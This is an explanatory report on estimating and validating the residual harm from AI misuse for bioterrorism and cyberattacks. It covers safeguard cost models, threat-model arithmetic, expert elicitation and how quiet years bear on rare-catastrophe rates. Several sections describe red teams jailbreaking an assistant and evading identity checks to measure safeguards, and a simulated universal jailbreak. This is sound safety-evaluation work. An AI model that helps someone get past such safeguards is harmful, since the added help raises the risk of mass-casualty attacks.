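# How estimates of residual AI misuse harm can be checked when no catastrophe has occurred

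## What is an estimate of residual misuse harm, and what would it mean to validate one?

Residual misuse harm is the expected harm from people misusing an AI system after its developer has put safeguards in place. Analysts usually express it as deaths or financial losses per year. The main cases involve general-purpose systems helping people with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Developers use these estimates to decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards. A few jurisdictions have begun to require risk assessments by law, and regulators need to know whether the estimates are reliable.

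Estimates of residual misuse harm are hard to check because the harm has not happened. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this general problem an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An estimate of residual harm is a way of deciding in the meantime, so its users have to ask what could show it to be right or wrong before a catastrophe occurs.

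### Safeguards, baseline and uplift

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to make misuse harder. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for an AI assistant. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, checks users' identities, screens requests and answers with separate classifier programs, and bans accounts. It also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals, so that it can block them.

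Residual harm is the harm that remains with all of this in force. This matches the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, which defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied. ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management quoted in BCM Institute's *Residual Risk*, notes that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. This makes it hard to quantify, since an analyst can only estimate harms that someone has thought of.

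Baseline harm is the harm expected from the same kind of attack if the AI system were not available. Uplift is how much using the system increases an attacker's chance of success, speed or reach.

Burglary is a useful comparison. Suppose a town has 200 burglaries a year, and a shop starts selling an electric lock pick that opens nine out of ten household locks in a workshop test. If local burglars break windows anyway, the pick helps them little and the town may still have 200 burglaries. If it tempts people who would never have broken a window, the number might rise to 260. If the shop sells only to licensed locksmiths, but a few picks still reach burglars, it might be 210. The workshop result is the same in all three cases. The number of burglaries depends on who gets the pick, what they could do before and what stands in their way, so further tests on locks would not reveal it.

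In the town with licensing, 210 and 10 are both reasonable figures to publish. The first counts every burglary with the tool on sale, and the second counts only those the tool adds to the baseline of 200. Estimates of AI misuse also need to state whether they measure total or added harm. Clymer and colleagues calculate added risk as the risk from the safeguarded assistant minus the risk in a world without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates this difference for each route of attack and adds up the results.

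A hacking benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which developers score their models, measures capability. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) treat capabilities as sources of risk and use the word "risk" only for what emerges when capabilities meet attackers and vulnerable targets. Company policies differ in which of the two they use. Anterola and colleagues compared the published thresholds at which AI companies promise stronger protections. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for cyber attacks was based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's was based on additional expected harm, so a model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

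Analysts estimate residual harm from three main sources. Threat models describe who might attack, by what steps and with what result, and they provide the structure of the calculation. Uplift experiments compare how well people perform a relevant task with and without the AI system. Experts estimate the quantities that nobody has measured, such as how many people would attempt an attack in a given year.

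### What the figure may assert

An estimate of "a hundred deaths a year" could be a best guess, the middle of a range, an upper bound, or a number to compare with a limit. A critic needs different evidence in each case.

A best guess of expected harm is wrong if it is far enough from the true expected harm to matter. This is hard to show because expected harm is an average over everything that might happen. Suppose an attack has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of killing a million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, yet nearly every year would have no deaths and no year would have 100. A decade without deaths is therefore weak evidence against the estimate. "Best guess" could also mean either the most likely outcome, which is zero here, or the average, which is 100. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, a discussion paper by a group within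 the Society for Risk Analysis, hold that expected losses can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, but not otherwise.

A range comes with a stated confidence level. For worldwide cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues adopt a figure of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti reached by combining victim surveys with spending on defence. Such a range is wrong if the true value falls outside it, but someone who gives many 90 percent ranges should miss about one time in ten. Missing half the time would be strong evidence that their ranges are unreliable, but a single miss would not. Someone can avoid most misses by giving very wide ranges, but those are seldom useful.

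Readers also need to know what uncertainty the range includes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask each expert for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. They explain that these intervals express the expert's uncertainty within the bounds of the model. The intervals don't include the chance that the model leaves out a whole route of attack.

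An upper-bound claim is that harm is no higher than a stated figure, so it is still true if the actual harm is a hundred times lower. Engineers sometimes give an upper bound alongside a central estimate. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014), a critique of quantitative risk assessment in safety engineering, uses the example of a reactor leak with a probability of one in a million per operating year, and 95 percent confidence that the probability is no higher than one in 100,000.

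An estimate intended as an upper bound can fail by omission. If an analyst models ten routes of attack correctly but misses an eleventh, the result is only a lower bound on total harm. Jackson and colleagues report a concern from their workshop that many current methods cover only some scenarios and so may work as lower bounds, whereas setting thresholds and giving safety assurances require upper bounds. Loss records are also incomplete. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the worldwide estimate, and Anterola and colleagues treat that sum as a lower bound.

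Clymer and colleagues try to ensure their estimate errs on the high side by making cautious assumptions at every step. For example, the people who test the safeguards must on average be more competent than the novices the safeguards are meant to stop, and the test requests must represent what those novices would ask for. An outsider can challenge this upper bound by disputing any one of these assumptions.

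A comparison with a threshold is a claim that harm is below (or above) some limit. The claim is wrong only if the true harm is on the other side of the limit, so the accuracy needed depends on how far the estimate is from the limit. Rae and colleagues imagine an aircraft system that must fail dangerously less than once in a million flight hours and has an estimated rate of 0.8 per million. If the true rate is a quarter higher than the estimate, an unsafe system passes. With a limit of 1,000 deaths and an estimate of 10, the true number could be fifty times the estimate and the decision would still be right.

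Comparisons can also fail because the two sides measure different things. Anterola and colleagues compared their $500 billion cybercrime figure with the billion-dollar trigger in California's SB 53, a law on severe AI risks. The trigger covers property damage from a single incident, while the cybercrime figure is an annual total that includes spending on defence. They therefore kept the figure only as an order-of-magnitude anchor.

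### Four kinds of checking

People who say they have checked an estimate may have checked its arithmetic, its inputs, its output against real outcomes, or the calibration of whoever supplied the probabilities. An estimate can pass some of these tests and fail others.

An auditor can check the arithmetic by rerunning the calculation to see whether the total follows from the inputs. Sensitivity analysis goes a little further, with the auditor varying one input across its plausible range and measuring how much the total changes. Jackson and colleagues see this as a partial substitute for outside evidence, because an error in an input matters less if the total barely responds to it. They add that a model can have such strengths and still misrepresent the world. Repeating the whole analysis with a second team is a harder test. Rae and colleagues point out that if two teams apply the same method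 to the same problem and get very different answers, the disagreement limits how accurate the method can be. If the teams agree, they may still have made the same mistake.

Checking the inputs means comparing individual numbers with evidence or having a knowledgeable reviewer assess them. Murray and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of review. They gave one of their cybersecurity experts twelve probabilities to assess, after falsifying three of them and the written reasons for those three. The expert objected to all three. This suggests he was paying attention, but he was one person, and catching planted errors does not establish that the other nine numbers were right. Some inputs can be checked against better evidence. For instance, an uplift experiment can measure how much an AI system helps novices with one step of an attack, and an analyst can compare the result with the value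 in the model before updating it.

Validation means checking the model's output against evidence that was not used to build it. Analysts can easily break this condition. If they set the baseline from a decade of incident reports, agreement with those reports confirms very little. Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical forecast can at least be tested this way. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage over the baseline and yearly harm figures show no effect, people can ask why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to show to be wrong.

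Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gave a 30 percent chance. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known results, so it can assess a forecaster, panel or method, but it cannot show whether one particular figure is correct. Someone might also be well calibrated on questions with known answers but badly calibrated on attacks that nobody has seen.

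What counts as a valid estimate depends on what a probability means, which is disputed. It can be read as a frequency, the share of cases in which the event would occur if the situation repeated endlessly. It can also be read as a degree of belief, so that a probability of 0.1 expresses the same uncertainty as drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* (Aven and Heide, 2009) showed that under the frequency reading, a valid assessment comes close to the true risk, while under the degree-of-belief reading, an assessment can be valid if its probabilities adequately describe the assessor's own uncertainty. The second standard is easier to meet, and an honest panel could meet it while being badly mistaken about the world. A regulator who compares the estimate with a limit on deaths seems to need the first standard, or something near it.

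### Why validation is so hard here

Validating a model ordinarily means comparing its predictions with outcomes. If a flood model gives a river a one-in-ten chance of flooding each year, a century of records should show about ten floods, and thirty would count heavily against the model. Jackson and colleagues contrast floods with AI, where this check is unavailable because the modelled catastrophes have not occurred and nobody has documented the near misses well enough for them to serve as a substitute. Without outcomes no one can show that a model is valid, yet the purpose of the model is to help people avoid those outcomes.

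Other fields that assess the risk of rare disasters face a similar problem. Rae and colleagues note that when an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, forty accident-free years at the plant are negligible evidence that it was correct. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, by Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, found that several industries use such analysis widely but that academics have studied its validation much less. Aven and colleagues recall an old argument that predictions of rare events may be among the questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer.

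There is more data on cyber misuse than on biological misuse, but it is still limited. Workshop participants complained that damage estimates vary greatly between sources and that the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record whether an AI system was involved. They also expected that as AI becomes part of attackers' ordinary work, there will be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline, and experiments with recruited participants may become the only way to estimate uplift. There is almost nothing to count for biological weapons, although Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks in recent years does set some upper limit.

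The people who build these models have mostly been frank about their limits. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the team that developed the six-step method of Murray and colleagues, applies that method to cyber attacks, using estimates from both language models and human experts. It advises against using the numbers directly for decisions without further validation, because using language models as estimators is still experimental. Anterola and colleagues produced illustrative figures for cyber attacks from parameter values they largely chose themselves. When they applied the same equations to biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number and instead set out what was missing.

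## How is the number built from a threat model?

An analyst turns a threat model into a risk model by attaching numbers to it. In the simplest version, the expected harm per year is the number of attempts in a year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success would do.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical threat model, people with little scientific training try to start an epidemic. All the figures here are fictional. Five people make a serious attempt each year, and a successful attempt kills 100,000 people. An attempt has a 0.05 percent chance of success without access to an AI system, 0.4 percent with access to a model that answers every request, and 0.1 percent if that model has safeguards.

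| | No AI system | Unprotected model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 250 | 2,000 | 500 |

Baseline harm is 250 deaths a year and residual harm is 500, so the safeguarded model adds 250, which is the residual uplift. The unprotected model would have added 1,750, so the safeguards remove six-sevenths of the added harm. With safeguards in place, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 0.5 percent a year, or roughly one success every 200 years.

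Residual harm is a product, so an error in any factor changes it by the same proportion. If there are ten attempts a year instead of five, residual harm doubles from 500 deaths to 1,000. The residual uplift is more sensitive to error because it is the difference between two small numbers. If the chance of success without AI were 0.08 percent instead of 0.05, the uplift would fall from 250 deaths to 100, while residual harm would stay at 500. So a developer who claims that a model adds little harm also needs good evidence about what attackers can do without it.

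In a real estimate, each of these numbers needs a source. The chance that an attacker succeeds despite the safeguards is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on how long attackers will keep trying to get around them.

### From time spent jailbreaking to deaths

Clymer and colleagues propose a way of calculating the success chance with safeguards. They treat an AI assistant as something that saves attackers time, and safeguards as something that costs them time. The calculation needs three ingredients:

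- a time-cost curve, which gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time spent on the attack;
- a "willingness to pay" distribution, which describes how long novices will keep going before they give up;
- an evasion cost curve, which gives the time needed to get a certain number of harmful requests past the safeguards.

Experts on the threat estimate how long novices will persist. They also draw two curves for the time an attack takes, one for a world without the assistant and one for a world with an unprotected assistant, using capability tests for the second. The developer measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards with a red team, a group of people it pays to break them. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of an attack, and the red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to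 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). Red-teamers may take the requests in any order, which makes their job easier than a real attacker's. The developer does not ban their accounts, but adds the time they would have lost to a ban to their recorded time. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to get past the identity checks.

The expected harm per year is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

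where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers persist. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The uplift is $R$ for the safeguarded assistant minus $R$ for a world with no assistant.

Safeguards enter through another equation:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

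Here $r$ is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, $Q$ is the number he makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and $E(r)$ is the number of days it takes him to evade the safeguards for all $r$ requests. If he would have reached a certain chance of success after $r/Q$ days without safeguards, he reaches the same chance $E(r)$ days later with them.

The success chances in the worked example could come from such a model. Suppose that 90 percent of attackers give up after one month and the other 10 percent after six months, and that the safeguards double the time everything takes. An attacker would then need six months with the safeguarded model to do what takes three months with the unprotected one.

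| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success, no AI system | Success, unprotected model | Success, model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 90% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Six months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Average | | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The safeguards stop every impatient attacker, because two weeks' worth of help is not enough to succeed. They do much less against patient attackers, who account for all of the residual harm. If patient attackers made up 20 percent of the total instead of 10, baseline harm would double to 500 deaths, residual harm to 1,000, and uplift to 500, but the red team's results would not change. A developer could therefore test its safeguards thoroughly and still get the estimate wrong by misjudging how many attackers are patient.

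The May 2025 paper by Clymer and colleagues appears to contain a misprint. Its equation for a world without the assistant uses the success curve of the unprotected assistant, although the paper defines a separate no-assistant curve just above the equation. As printed, the equation would make the baseline in the worked example 2,000 deaths a year. The uplift would then be 500 minus 2,000, meaning that the safeguarded assistant would save 1,500 lives a year. The description in the text makes clear that the equation should use the no-assistant curve.

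The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution:

- Novices never succeed with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they fall evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes.
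- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, and just spend longer on them.
- Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing meaningful from making more.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed looks like the weakest of these. If an assistant encourages people who would not otherwise have tried, the number of attempts rises even if the safeguards work as measured. In the worked example, one extra attempt a year would add 100 deaths to a residual uplift of 250. A cautious developer would have to assume more attempts with the assistant than without it.

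Expected harm doesn't depend on whether the attackers succeed independently. If all five used the same jailbreak, so that they succeeded or failed together, expected deaths would still be 500 a year, but there would be a 0.1 percent chance of 500,000 deaths instead of a 0.5 percent chance of 100,000. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would want to know whether the attackers' successes are linked in this way.

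Residual harm can also change after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer any request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's threshold because attackers needed time to use the model's help. They conclude that a developer in this position could safely take a month to respond. Responding this way would not work for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, which they leave as an open problem. They call the simulation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters.

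### Nine models of cyber attack

Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI use a six-stage method that starts from the attack and breaks it into steps. Analysts choose scenarios, split each into factors, and estimate the factors for a world where attackers do not use AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise. Finally, they combine the answers by simulation.

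*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs, through ransomware, to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the expected loss in dollars per year is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Counting attackers and attempts per attacker separately makes it possible to distinguish AI that attracts new attackers from AI that lets existing ones attack more often.

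For the chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. An attack succeeds only if every tactic included in the scenario succeeds. Experts estimate the chance of each tactic given that the previous one worked, and the product of these chances is the chance of the whole attack:

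$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1)\times P(s_2\mid s_1)\times\dots\times P(s_n\mid s_{n-1})$$

If an attacker gets in half the time, gains control of the network in 40 percent of those cases, and does the intended damage in 20 percent of those, the attack succeeds 4 percent of the time.

The team builds the threat model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution and arrows show what it depends on. Most of the arrows start from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Once the experts have linked the benchmark scores to the factors in the threat model, anyone can enter a new AI model's scores and get an estimated loss. The links are weak for some factors, such as phishing, which depends on how well a model can deceive people, an ability neither benchmark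 measures.

The experts give ranges, so the team uses Monte Carlo sampling to carry that uncertainty into the total. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from a distribution fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values to get one possible annual loss. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results is the range for the total. All the values in a round come from the same expert because someone who expects many attackers may also expect high damage. Mixing experts within a round would let some high and low answers cancel out and make the total look more certain than it is.

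The team compared attackers with no AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Expected losses were higher with the 2025 systems than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and losses from amateur phishing rose the most. Losses were higher still with the hypothetical AI. No single factor explained the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

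In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top state teams, expected losses fell when attackers used the 2025 systems. This was partly because of how the team estimated AI's effect. Human experts made the estimates only for ransomware against small firms, and a language model playing five different experts supplied the rest. Its answers suggested that current tools might hinder skilled attackers. It also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average even when it predicted little change. It seems doubtful that the fall is good evidence about real espionage.

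The size of the increases also depends on whether human experts or a language model made the estimates. For the one scenario that both estimated, the experts' estimates sometimes gave an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's. The team suspects that its other results may be too low for the same reason.

None of these figures is an estimate of residual harm. The team assumed that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. It left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them, and suggested that later versions could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the worked example, this probability would be one in seven, which would raise the success chance from 0.05 to 0.1 percent instead of 0.4 percent. An analyst would have to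 apply this probability only to the increase, since attackers who fail to get access can still do whatever they could do before.

The team describes its results as illustrations, not forecasts, and warns against basing decisions on the exact numbers. It considers the results more useful for comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most. Even comparisons need some care, because the language model's ranges are wide enough that an estimated increase could really be a decrease.

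### A model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied a similar approach to a single biological scenario. In it, one person or a group of up to five, acting without a state or terrorist organisation behind them, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplied six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
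- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic;
- the deaths if it does.

He estimated the early factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology (about 150,000 worldwide with the means to try), people with science or engineering degrees (about 20 million) and everyone else he counted (about 200 million). His evidence included past terrorist cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews, and a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions).

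Righetti then considered what would happen if AI systems passed two tests. They would pass the first if a controlled trial found that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to complete a demanding virology task in a laboratory, and the second if a panel of judges rated attack plans that graduates produced with AI as satisfactory. He estimated that the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent for the higher figure. The chance would rise proportionally less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable lack doctorates, and he judged them less likely to try. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000.

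These figures come from the full report. The web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and about 10,000 expected deaths a year. GovAI, the research institute that published the report, presents these as the author's conclusions. The percentages match the median answers of the eleven specialists and superforecasters who reviewed the report, but those reviewers estimated a rise in expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Anyone citing the estimate should say which version they mean.

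Righetti's central figure, a 0.15 percent chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, comes to 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. With AI, the same calculation gives about 26,000, but he reports 14,000. The gap probably arises because the reported totals are medians (the chart that shows them marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles), while 2.5 million is closer to an average, which rare, enormous epidemics can pull far above the median. If the totals follow a lognormal curve, a common lopsided shape, the published ranges imply averages about four times the medians. Someone who compares the reported totals with a limit on expected deaths, which are an average, could therefore be using a number that is several times too low.

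The number of people who would try may be the least certain factor. Public records miss plots that fail early or that the police keep quiet. For ricin, a plant poison, public incidents in the United States suggest about 0.3 cases a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. He also found specialists and forecasters split into two camps on whether anyone could currently identify a virus that would cause an epidemic. He settled on a 20 percent chance that a release would cause one, relying heavily on private conversations that outsiders cannot examine.

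Righetti's report provides some evidence on patience, which matters a lot in the model of Clymer and colleagues. He used past plots and survey answers to estimate that about 16 percent (range 7 to 40 percent) of people who put in a month of effort would continue for six months. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The range is wide enough to change a residual estimate several-fold, even before considering how well the safeguards work.

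Righetti's figures, like the cyber figures, leave out safeguards, because he wanted to show the value of adding them. Clymer and colleagues include safeguards but supply no real-world numbers. To estimate residual harm using this work, a developer would have to combine the two approaches, and the estimate would carry the uncertainties of both.

### Linked steps and missing scenarios

The probabilities of an attack's steps can be multiplied only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has three steps and a typical attacker has a 10 percent chance at each. If the steps were independent, the attack would succeed 0.1 percent of the time, as in the worked example with safeguards. But someone who passes the first step is probably more skilled than most. If that person's chance at each later step is 50 percent, the attack succeeds 2.5 percent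 of the time, and residual harm is 12,500 deaths a year instead of 500.

The SaferAI team asks experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. This works if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones, and if the experts picture the unusual attacker who has got that far. The team admits that the questions are hard, because an attacker may use the same tactic several times and the expert has to combine all those uses into one probability.

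Links between the larger factors are harder to model. If a type of attack became more profitable, more criminals would take it up, and victims would spend more on defence. In the cyber models, the number of attackers and the damage per attack both depend on benchmark scores, but neither affects the other. Righetti partly allows for such a link by assuming that people with more expertise are more likely to try, and suggests that future work could model the link formally.

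A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, has a related weakness. If it depends on ten independent claims, each with a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90 percent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this problem partly applies to their own method, but believe that ranges and simulation still let them make confident claims about the total.

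However, simulation cannot make up for scenarios the analyst has missed. Suppose the analyst in the worked example overlooked a small organised group that attempts an attack once every ten years with a 5 percent chance of success. This group would add 500 expected deaths a year and double the residual harm, even though it makes only one attempt for every fifty by the individuals.

The way analysts choose scenarios can make omissions more likely. The SaferAI team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, which makes sense for estimating current losses but tends to exclude new kinds of attack. New attacks are also hard to fit into the method. If hobbyists never attack nuclear facilities today, the baseline is zero, so experts cannot say how many times higher AI would make it and have to guess the number of future attacks directly. Righetti left out states, larger groups and anthrax,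 and suggests that his figure is best read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level of capability. Clymer and colleagues' argument holds only if the assistant cannot raise the risk above the threshold by any route other than the one the developer modelled. Their evidence for this is expert assessment of the capability tests.

### Many narrow questions or one direct one?

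Breaking the problem up may not lead to a better answer. An alternative is to show experts the AI system, tell them everything known about what it can do, and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year.

The main argument for the direct question is that experts can include things the model leaves out. A cybercrime specialist knows that victims improve their defences after heavy losses, that governments might step in, and that defenders can use AI to fix their own software. She can allow for all of this in one answer, but not when asked about a single tactic. She may also know things about a system that its benchmark scores don't measure. On this view, agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. Experts who accept every input but disagree with the total must disagree with how the analyst combined the inputs, and that disagreement doesn't appear in the model.

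Supporters of asking about each step separately argue that experts asked for a total may each be imagining a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. They also find that experts can reason more easily about a specific step. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that people gave better estimates when they broke a problem into parts, but it is unclear whether this holds for problems where attackers and defenders react to each other. Unlike a single total, separate estimates also show which steps contribute most to the risk.

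Whether to ask experts narrow questions or ask them for the total directly probably depends on where most of the uncertainty lies. Narrow questions should help if it lies in the individual numbers. But if it lies in how attackers, victims and governments will respond, experts could answer every narrow question perfectly and the total could still be badly wrong. The second case seems more likely for cyber attacks, where both sides adapt quickly. Even so, narrow questions make the estimate easier to check, because an outsider can compare one probability with new evidence and change it, whereas a direct estimate can only be accepted or rejected as a whole.

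Asking the same experts for both the individual factors and an overall estimate would help to settle the matter. If a panel agreed with every figure in the worked example but expected 5,000 deaths a year instead of 500, the gap would suggest that the model had left out something important. The SaferAI team has not yet made this comparison for its cyber models. Righetti came closer, since his reviewers gave their own values for the factors as well as overall judgements, and their results were similar to his or somewhat lower. But they were reviewing his analysis, so his figures may have influenced theirs.

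## What does a record without catastrophes show?

Basic probability shows that years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against estimates of residual harm that imply a high rate of catastrophe. But those years barely help distinguish between the low rates that developers and regulators argue about.

### The rule of three

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, $p$, of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of $n$ quiet years in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the more surprising a long quiet run would be. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of $p$ if it gives the observed run a chance of less than 5 percent, so the highest value that survives satisfies

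$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ years without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. The exact bound on the yearly probability $p$ solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. For ten years without a catastrophe, the rule gives 30 percent and the exact formula gives 26 percent. These results are closer than they look, because a rate of 0.30 catastrophes a year means a 26 percent chance of at least one in a given year.

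| Quiet years | Yearly chances that the record excludes |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 50 | above 5.8% |
| 100 | above 3.0% |
| 600 | above 0.5% |

The rule of three is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster cannot exclude a risk of 3 percent per patient, so a report of zero complications may mean little.

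*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 percent confidence" means that, if the true rate were above the bound, a record this quiet would have had at most a 5 percent chance of occurring. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what someone believed before looking at the record.

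### Telling 0.5 percent from 2 percent

A regulator may want to know whether the true risk is several times higher than a developer's estimate. In the invented bioterrorism example, the yearly chance of a successful attack was about 0.5 percent with the safeguards and 2 percent without them. If the developer claims 0.5 percent but the true figure is 2 percent, the safeguards are not reducing the risk.

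The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation distinguishes between two hypotheses. It is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

| Observation | Probability if the yearly chance is 0.5% | Probability if it is 2% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 quiet years | 95% | 82% | 1.16 in favour of 0.5% |
| 100 quiet years | 61% | 13% | 4.6 in favour of 0.5% |
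| 200 quiet years | 37% | 1.8% | 21 in favour of 0.5% |
| A catastrophe in a given year | 0.5% | 2% | 4 in favour of 2% |

Ten years without a catastrophe are only 1.16 times as probable at the developer's estimate of 0.5 percent a year as at 2 percent a year, so they are almost no evidence for the estimate. An auditor who wanted a ratio of 20 before accepting it would have to wait about 200 years. Even if the estimate is correct, the chance of 200 years without a catastrophe is only 37 percent, so one would probably occur before the record could confirm the estimate.

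A single catastrophe would offset the evidence from about ninety quiet years, but it would not prove the developer wrong. Someone who had thought the developer's 0.5 percent figure ten times as likely as the 2 percent figure should still think it two and a half times as likely after the catastrophe. Quiet years and single catastrophes are therefore both poor tests of the estimate, so later tests rely on lesser events.

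### The answer depends on the starting point

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If a regulator initially considers a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.5 percent and one of 2 percent equally likely, then after ten years without a catastrophe she would assign a 54 percent probability to the lower figure. Her expected value for the yearly risk would fall from 1.25 percent to 1.19 percent.

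Most people would consider a range of possible catastrophe rates. A simple way to represent this is an exponential prior, which treats low rates as more plausible than high ones. If the prior's average is $1/b$ catastrophes a year, then after $n$ quiet years the average falls to $1/(b+n)$ and the 95 percent upper bound becomes about $3/(b+n)$. The prior therefore has the same effect as $b$ earlier quiet years. Browne discusses this version of the rule, due to Jovanovic and Levy, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*.

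Under the same prior, the chance that the next $t$ years will also be quiet is $(b+n)/(b+n+t)$. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a more general version of this formula for computer failures. Setting $b=0$ treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand.

| Belief before the record | Average yearly rate after 10 quiet years | 95% upper bound | Chance that the next 10 years are quiet |
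|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally plausible | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Average of 2% a year | 1.7% | 5.0% | 86% |
| Average of 0.5% a year | 0.48% | 1.4% | 95% |

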